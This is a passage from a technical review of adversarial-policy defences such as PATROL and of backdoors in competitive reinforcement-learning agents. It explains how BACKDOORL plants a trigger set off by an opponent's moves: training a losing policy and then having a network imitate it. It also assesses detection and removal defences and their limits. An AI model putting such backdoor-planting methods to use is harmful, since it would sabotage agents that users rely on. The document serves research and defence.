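This gap is never negative. If $\pi_u$ and $\sigma_v$ are the strongest opponents that could exist, it is zero only at an equilibrium.

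### Does the theorem hold?

Guo and colleagues state that the algorithm converges to an approximate equilibrium, in which both inequalities hold to within an error $\epsilon$. The error comes from estimating the value function and shrinks as the number of recorded games grows. The theorem assumes a smooth value function and a learning rate within certain bounds. Guo and colleagues say the theorem holds even when the value function is neither convex nor concave, as it is in any game played by neural networks.

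The proof doesn't support that last claim. To show that each update brings the policies closer to the equilibrium, the proof requires the value function to be concave in the first player's policy and convex in the second's, meaning that it lies below its tangent as the first policy changes and above it as the second does. The paper derives these properties from an inequality about a single small update, which doesn't imply them. The proof therefore works, at best, for games that already have these properties, although the theorem was supposed to cover games that don't.

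The proof also requires $K$ to be large enough that the population contains the strongest possible opponent. This assumes that most of the problem is already solved, because finding that opponent is what the attacker is trying to do. With $K=1$, each policy's only opponent is its own partner, so $E$ is zero for any pair of policies, including a victim that always plays heads against an adversary that always plays tails. Guo and colleagues used $K=2$ in their experiments.

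The gap can be zero even when the policies are not at an equilibrium. Suppose the opponent's moves have no effect, so the first player only has to find its own best policy, and its value function has a low peak and a high one. If every policy in the population starts near the low peak, small updates will take them all to the top of it and leave them there. The gap is then zero, but the first player could still do better by switching to the policy at the high peak.

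Results in complexity theory also give reason for doubt. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2021), by Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, proved that even approximate local solutions to such problems are so hard to find in general that theorists expect no efficient method. This doesn't strictly contradict PATROL's theorem, which guarantees eventual convergence but gives no bound on how long it takes. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) makes a more modest claim, proving convergence to an equilibrium only for an idealized game with exact updates and an added penalty that keeps the adversary from straying too far.

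### What happened in the experiments

PATROL may work better than self-play even if the theorem fails. Guo and colleagues first tried it on matching pennies and six games in which one player picks a number $x$ to minimize a function and the other picks $y$ to maximize it. PATROL reached the listed equilibrium in all seven. Three versions of self-play and an older method called fictitious play each settled on a fixed policy in at most 5 of 14 cases, counting each player in each game separately.

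In at least one of these games, however, the listed answer is wrong. The function is

$$f(x,y)=x^3-9x^2-2x^3y^2$$

with both numbers between −50 and 50, and the listed equilibrium is $x=6$, $y=0$, where $f=-108$. If $y$ stays at 0, the first player can move to $x=-50$ and bring $f$ down to −147,500. PATROL therefore stopped at a merely local equilibrium, as self-play can. In another game, the listed equilibrium has $x=-4$ although the paper restricts $x$ to between 0 and 50, which may just be a misprint.

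The six complex games are more informative. The table shows how often each player beat a self-play opponent, depending on how the player's policy was trained.

| Game | First player, self-play | First player, PATROL | Second player, self-play | Second player, PATROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 18% | 42% | 82% | 86% |
| Kick And Defend | 45% | 85% | 54% | 51% |
| Sumo Humans | 44% | 55% | 79% | 80% |
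| Sumo Ants | 42% | 54% | 28% | 40% |
| Pong | 50% | 52% | 50% | 53% |
| StarCraft II | 50% | 76% | 50% | 74% |

PATROL did better in eleven of the twelve comparisons, though sometimes by only a point or two. It took about 1.8 times as long to train (41.5 hours instead of 24 for You Shall Not Pass).

It is less clear that the gain comes from choosing the strongest opponent. In You Shall Not Pass, Guo and colleagues also trained PATROL with one and with three pairs. The first player won 18% of games with self-play, 33% with one pair of PATROL, 42% with two and 44% with three. PATROL can't choose between opponents when it has only one pair, so more than half of the improvement must come from something else in the training.

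They then ran the most important test of a defence, training new adversaries against the finished policies with two attacks: that of Gleave and colleagues, and the 2021 attack that rewards changes in the victim's actions. In five of the six games, adversaries from both attacks won significantly less often against PATROL than against the best version of self-play, with p-values of 0.04 or lower. In Sumo Ants, the p-values ranged from 0.53 to 0.98, so there is no evidence that PATROL helped. Guo and colleagues point out that the attack is weak in that game anyway.

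They also report that the adversaries trained against PATROL's policies won less often than those policies' original partners did, which they take as confirming the guarantee. The result means that the attacks found no weakness the partners had missed. But an attack that does worse than a known opponent hasn't found the worst case, so a better attack might still succeed.

### How much the guarantee is worth

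Even a true equilibrium guarantees only a minimum win rate, which can be low. In You Shall Not Pass, PATROL's first player won 24% of games against its own partner, so its guaranteed win rate can't be higher than that. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum varies from game to game and that they cannot promise any particular win rate.

The guarantee also requires a zero-sum game, while Guo's ICML paper argues that most real games are not zero-sum. An equilibrium rules out only changes that would benefit the opponent, so one based on the players' own rewards offers no protection against the blocker that lies down. The developer can avoid this by training the victim against an opponent whose reward is the negative of the victim's. This restores the guarantee in theory, but the victim may then learn to defend against opponents that no attacker would use.

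Guo and colleagues tested this case once, by adding intermediate rewards to You Shall Not Pass and using the ICML attack. The adversary won 71% of games against PATROL's first player and 77% against the first player trained by self-play. Against the second players, it won 23% and 29%, respectively. PATROL still helped, but it lowered the adversary's win rate by only six percentage points in each role.

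Later work has looked for better adversaries to train against. *Keep on Going* (2025), on humanoid robots, rejects the zero-sum set-up because it produces adversaries too weak to be useful for training. Its adversary has the same objective as Guo's ICML attack. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) requires the adversary's policy to be a best response to some other policy, which keeps it from learning moves that no player would have reason to make. Neither approach deals with attacks from a third party. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker controls a neutral agent among several other agents. Simple retraining fails against this attack, and the paper notes that PATROL's theory covers only two-player zero-sum games.

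Larger populations are another option, but *DiffFP* (2025) notes that their benefits diminish with size and that a limited training budget leaves their opponents half-trained. Populations can still help. In a two-player game in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), almost all agents trained with two-player methods, some of which use populations, were harder to exploit than a single-player agent pretrained with PPO. An agent trained with independent PPO, in which each player learns separately, still lost to a newly trained opponent in 96% of games when playing one side and 91% when playing the other.

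*GARIP* (2026) keeps a single policy and stabilizes self-play by tying that policy to a running average of its own past. The paper tests the policy on a simple coin-collecting game and four board games by freezing it and training a new opponent against it. In the coin game, GARIP and the algorithm behind DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego, were the hardest to exploit. In most of the board games, the new opponent got 400 training updates, or 40% of the 1,000 used for the policy it attacked. That share is far larger than the 5% that was enough to beat the retrained KataGo, although these games are much smaller than Go.

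## Backdoors set off by an opponent's moves

A dishonest developer can build a weakness into an agent, whereas an attacker who trains an adversarial policy has to find one in somebody else's agent. PATROL doesn't protect against these backdoors, which its threat model excludes, and neither does any other method that relies on the developer being honest.

### From a patch on the screen to a legal move

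The best-known earlier attack is TrojDRL, which Kiourti and colleagues published in 2020. While training an agent on Atari games, the attacker adds a small patch, typically 3 × 3 pixels, to some of the frames and gives the agent a high reward for responding with a bad action. The trained agent plays normally until the patch appears. The attacker has to alter the agent's observation during play to insert the patch, which raises the access problem described earlier.

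*BACKDOORL* avoids this problem by using the opponent's actions as the trigger. In the main experiments, the opponent stands still for a few steps. A 2020 attack on a traffic-control system was a partial precedent, in which a malicious car set off the backdoor by speeding up or slowing down. But as Wang and colleagues point out, that system only observes the cars and doesn't compete with them.

The simplest backdoor would be a rule in the agent's code that follows a normal policy until the trigger appears and a losing policy from then on, but a user who inspects the code would notice it. Wang and colleagues therefore use the rule only to produce examples, and train a single network to copy it:

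1. Train the losing policy $\pi_{\text{fail}}$. This adapts the attack of Gleave and colleagues: freeze the opponent, then train the victim to lose to it.
2. Record games in which the victim follows the rule above and the opponent plays normally, except that it sometimes performs the trigger.
3. Train a network to imitate the victim's recorded actions. The recordings leave out the variable that marks whether the trigger has occurred, so the network has to recognize it from the opponent's movements.

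The network also needs a memory, because the victim must go on losing after the opponent has started moving again. Wang and colleagues use an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that carries information from one step to the next. Its memory fades, so the victim should lose quickly. If $r_t$ is the victim's normal reward, the losing policy maximizes

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\,(c-r_t),\qquad c<0$$

The constant $c$ is a penalty for every step that the game continues, so the agent learns to lose quickly. An agent that does nothing loses more slowly. In Run to Goal (Ants), an idle ant blocks its opponent's path, and the game lasts 266 steps on average, compared with 223 for the trained loser. In the humanoid version, the game lasts 110 steps with an idle agent and 54 with the trained loser.

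### How much damage the trigger does

The table gives the victim's wins, ties and losses in percent, over 1,000 games per setting.

| Game | Clean agent | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (Ants) | 51.0 / 3.0 / 46.0 | 49.9 / 5.1 / 45.0 | 23.8 / 2.4 / 73.8 |
| Run to Goal (Humans) | 47.4 / 1.4 / 51.2 | 47.1 / 0.7 / 52.2 | 9.9 / 69.3 / 20.8 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5 / 0 / 50.5 | 49.9 / 0 / 50.1 | 17.0 / 0 / 83.0 |
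| Sumo Humans | 35.5 / 34.4 / 30.1 | 28.1 / 42.2 / 29.7 | 10.9 / 54.7 / 34.4 |

In You Shall Not Pass and Run to Goal (Ants), the backdoored victim plays like a clean agent until the trigger appears, and then loses most of its games.

In Run to Goal (Humans), the trigger lowers the victim's win rate more than in any other game, but the victim also loses less often because most matches end in a tie. The victim's losses are the attacker's wins, so the trigger cuts the attacker's win rate from 52% to 21%. It therefore helps an attacker sabotage the victim but not win. Wang and colleagues write that the trigger raises the failure rate by 4 to 33 points, a range that excludes this game.

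The sumo backdoor is harder to hide. Even without the trigger, the agent wins only 28.1% of games, compared with 35.5% for a clean one. It also seems to react to much more than the trigger. In *PolicyCleanse*, a defence against this attack, Junfeng Guo (not Wenbo Guo), Li and colleagues (2022) found that an untrained opponent making unfamiliar movements would probably set off the backdoor too. They suspect the network had overfitted to normal opponents.

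The experiments also lack a control in which a clean agent faces the trigger. An opponent that stands still might make any agent play worse, in which case the drop would not be due to the backdoor alone. *SHINE*, a later defence paper by Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024), makes this comparison for three of the games. Its clean agents won 50.2% of games with the trigger and 51.2% without it in You Shall Not Pass, and the difference was also about one percentage point in Sumo Humans and Run to Goal (Ants). Its backdoored agents won only 10–18% of games with the trigger, so the backdoor does cause the drop in these three games.

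A longer trigger generally does more damage but is easier to notice. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim won 27.8% of games after a five-step trigger, 19.9% after ten steps and none after thirty. Most games against the triggered victim last only 60–70 steps, so an opponent that stands still for thirty of them is easy to notice. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the trigger as indiscernible to the human eye in all their experiments.

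They give self-driving cars and automated trading as reasons to study the attack, but test it only on simulated bodies. Guo has since co-authored a NeurIPS 2025 paper on a backdoor attack against driving agents whose trigger involves the movements of several other vehicles.

### Why more normal training does not remove it

The simplest defence is fine-tuning, which means training the suspect agent further on ordinary games. Wang and colleagues did this for 200 passes over 1,000 ordinary games. With the trigger present, the victim's win rate rose from 23.8% to 39.0% in Run to Goal (Ants), from 17.0% to 23.8% in You Shall Not Pass and from 10.9% to 22.5% in Sumo Humans. In Run to Goal (Humans) it fell from 9.9% to 5.0%, which they attributed to overfitting. Another 500 passes changed the results by only about one percentage point.

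Their explanation is that normal games hardly ever contain the trigger, so fine-tuning strengthens the winning behaviour but does not train away the losing one. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) later got even less encouraging results in *BIRD*, which presents another defence. They fine-tuned five backdoored agents per game, and the win rates against the trigger moved by less than two points in all three games taken from *BACKDOORL*.

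Before a defender can make the network unlearn the trigger, they have to find it or something close enough to set off the same behaviour.

### Finding the trigger by playing against the agent

Junfeng Guo and colleagues search for the backdoor with an opponent. They freeze the suspect agent and use PPO to train the opponent to minimize its reward, much as an attacker would train an adversarial policy. But this opponent may act for only 10 steps against a humanoid or 40 against an ant. It then stands still for 50 steps while the defender watches whether the suspect falls over or, for an ant, collects an unusually low reward.

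A backdoored agent should keep failing after the opponent has stopped acting on it, which helps to distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary weakness. A clean runner may also collapse against an adversarial policy, but that opponent can act on it throughout the game.

The search doesn't succeed every time, so the researchers repeat it from different random starting conditions and call an agent backdoored if any run finds a trigger. They tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game and classified all of them correctly. With a single run, detection fell to about 80% in three of the games. A full search takes about six hours per agent on one graphics card.

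To remove the backdoor, they take games in which the agent failed, replace its actions with ones that earn more reward, and train it to imitate the corrected games along with normal ones. Win rates are at least 3% better than with fine-tuning.

An attacker who knows about the method can evade it by making the victim fail slowly, but this makes the backdoor much weaker, and in three of the four games its effect nearly disappears. Junfeng Guo and colleagues conclude that an attacker has little reason to do this. Their conclusion holds for this attack, whose victim has to fail before its memory fades, but an attacker might not face the same trade-off with a network that has a longer memory.

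### BIRD looks for inputs that the agent values too highly

Xuan Chen and colleagues start from the way attacks like TrojDRL train their victims. The attacker pays the agent a high reward for taking the bad action when the trigger is present, so the agent's value function should also predict a high reward there. The defender can look for a change $\Delta$ to the observation that makes this prediction as large as possible:

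$$\max_\Delta\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[Q(s+\Delta,\;\pi(s+\Delta))\big]$$

Here $Q$ is the value of taking a given action in a given state. Extra terms favour small, compact changes, as most patches are. The defender needs the agent's policy and value network, and a clean environment to test them in.

The next step is to add $\Delta$ to the agent's observations and measure the reward it really gets. If $\bar\eta$ is the average reward without the change and $\bar\eta_\Delta$ the average with it, the score is

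$$\phi=\frac{\bar\eta_\Delta-\bar\eta}{\eta_{\max}}$$

where $\eta_{\max}$ is the largest possible difference in reward. A clean agent should do about as well as before, or better. BIRD flags the agent as backdoored if $\phi\le-0.9$.

It then resets the 10–30 neurons that respond most strongly to $\Delta$ and retrains the agent with PPO on a mixture of altered and normal observations, while keeping its behaviour on the normal ones close to the original. The reset matters because the recovered trigger only approximates the real one. When the opponent used the real trigger in You Shall Not Pass, the repaired agent won 46.7% of games with the reset and 29.5% without it.

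The removal results are good, but detection is doubtful for backdoors of the *BACKDOORL* type. Xuan Chen and colleagues tested BIRD on five backdoored and five clean agents per game. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of backdoored agents found. In You Shall Not Pass, BIRD's F1 score was 0.667, the same as a detector would get by flagging all ten agents as backdoored.

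There are two likely reasons. First, the victim in *BACKDOORL* learns by imitation, so it never received a false reward that its value function could reveal. Second, the threshold doesn't suit the game. If $\eta_{\max}$ is the gap between always losing and always winning, an agent that normally wins 53% of its games can't score below −0.53, even if the trigger makes it lose every time. The experiments presumably used another scale or threshold, and the paper says that suboptimal agents need a different threshold.

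Newer attacks may weaken the value signal in Atari games too. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) describes attacks that plant backdoors while keeping the rewards within realistic limits.

### SHINE works backwards from failures

Yuan and colleagues drop the assumption of a clean environment. They argue that, for instance, the user of a driving agent can't easily build a realistic simulator that an attacker has no access to. SHINE instead starts from recordings of the agent failing in the environment where it operates, and some of those recordings must contain the trigger.

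SHINE first identifies the time steps that mattered most in the lost games, using EDGE, a method that Wenbo Guo and others published in 2021. EDGE fits a statistical model to predict a game's final reward and gives each time step a weight in the prediction. SHINE picks the steps with the highest weights, then looks for the smallest set of input features that still makes the agent choose the same actions at those steps. It treats these features as the trigger.

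The last stage is retraining with PPO in the operating environment. The agent has to earn more reward there without changing much in states where the trigger seems to be absent. Yuan and colleagues support this with a bound on how far the agent's expected reward $\eta$ in a clean environment can move when retraining turns policy $\pi$ into $\hat\pi$:

$$|\eta(\pi)-\eta(\hat\pi)|\;\le\;C\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

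KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier. The BIRD paper relies on the same inequality.

The bound on the change in expected reward, a constant $C$ times the divergence between the policies before and after retraining, is too strong as stated. For example, an agent might play a one-move game where one action earns 1 and the other 0, and pick the better action half the time. If retraining raises this to 51%, the expected reward changes by 0.01 and the divergence is about 0.0002, so $C$ has to be at least 50. If retraining raises it only to 50.1%, $C$ has to be at least 500. Smaller changes need ever larger constants, so no fixed $C$ works. A bound using the square root of the divergence does hold, but its guarantee is weaker for small changes. In practice, SHINE also limits the average divergence instead of the maximum, and only over states it has classified as clean.

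The experiments are more convincing than the theory. The table gives win rates in percent before and after each defence. The backdoored agents were trained separately for the two papers, so the comparison is only rough.

| Game | BIRD, trigger | BIRD, no trigger | SHINE, trigger | SHINE, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 16.5 → 46.7 | 52.8 → 48.2 | 17.9 → 48.2 | 49.8 → 49.5 |
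| Sumo Humans | 11.2 → 25.1 | 28.9 → 27.2 | 10.4 → 32.4 | 29.3 → 33.5 |
| Run to Goal (Ants) | 22.5 → 43.1 | 49.7 → 44.2 | 16.2 → 52.4 | 52.0 → 52.9 |

SHINE restores the agents to their normal level without weakening them, while BIRD lowers their performance in ordinary play by a few points. Much of SHINE's success comes from locating the trigger. When Yuan and colleagues retrained the You Shall Not Pass agent in the same environment but skipped that step, it won only 27.8% of games with the trigger, and its win rate in games without the trigger fell to 38.4%.

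SHINE also did not noticeably harm clean agents, so a user could apply it without first deciding whether an agent has a backdoor. However, it works only after an attack has happened. Yuan and colleagues report that 20 failed games are enough, which is acceptable in a video game but not in a self-driving car.

### How the defences fare in other hands

Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) wanted to use SHINE as a baseline on Atari games in *Plan2Cleanse*. They ran the official code and exchanged several emails with SHINE's first author, but could not reproduce the published results. Their test used patches on a screen, not an opponent's moves. The failure doesn't show that the published results are wrong, but it is a reason for caution about the strongest numbers in the table.

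Their own method looks for triggers with a tree search over the opponent's possible actions. During play, it replaces the agent's move whenever the opponent does something resembling a known trigger. It needs a simulator but no access to the agent's weights. In a humanoid game, it raised the win rate from 35% to 53%.

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tested another defence, a method by Bharti and colleagues that filters out whatever doesn't look like a normal game screen. It removed a white square from the corner of the Breakout screen but not a trigger consisting of one missing brick, which looks like part of the game. An opponent's legal move can too, so it poses the same difficulty. Vyas and colleagues didn't test BIRD or SHINE.

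*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026), whose first author is again Junfeng Guo, has the broadest comparison. PolicyGuard tries to detect a backdoor at the step where it becomes active. It reuses EDGE's Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. The defender fits the model to 20,000 episodes of normal play. The model then gives high uncertainty to a situation and action unlike anything in those episodes, and PolicyGuard treats this as a sign of an active backdoor. Because the model takes complete games as input, PolicyGuard fills in the unplayed part with endings from recorded games and averages the results.

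Guo and Huang measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Against *BACKDOORL*, PolicyGuard averaged 0.859 across four games, SHINE 0.796 and PolicyCleanse 0.718.

Guo and Huang also tested the if-rule that Wang and colleagues had rejected as too easy to spot. A user who can only query an agent over the internet can't see its code, so the rule is a realistic threat in that setting. PolicyCleanse dropped to 0.503, no better than chance, while PolicyGuard reached 0.878 and SHINE 0.810. Guo and Huang attribute PolicyCleanse's failure to the lack of a learned backdoor to optimize against. A simpler explanation is that a trained network also reacts to moves resembling the trigger, which can guide a search, whereas an if-rule may react only to the trigger itself.

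The comparison disadvantages the older methods. Guo and Huang gave none of them access to backdoor signals, although SHINE is designed to learn from failures that contain the trigger. PolicyCleanse was built to judge whole agents, not single steps. PolicyGuard's theorem that backdoored steps get higher uncertainty assumes that those steps lie farther from normal play in the model's internal representation, which is most of what had to be proved.

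PolicyGuard also worked against the attack by Rathbun and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.843 in Pong and 0.864 in Breakout. But it caught only 75–80% of the backdoored steps and raised a false alarm on about 10% of the normal ones. An episode of 200 steps, the longest that Guo and Huang use, would produce about 20 false alarms without any attack. PolicyGuard also doesn't determine what the agent should do after an alarm. Guo and Huang suggest switching to a safe default action, but a running humanoid may not have one.
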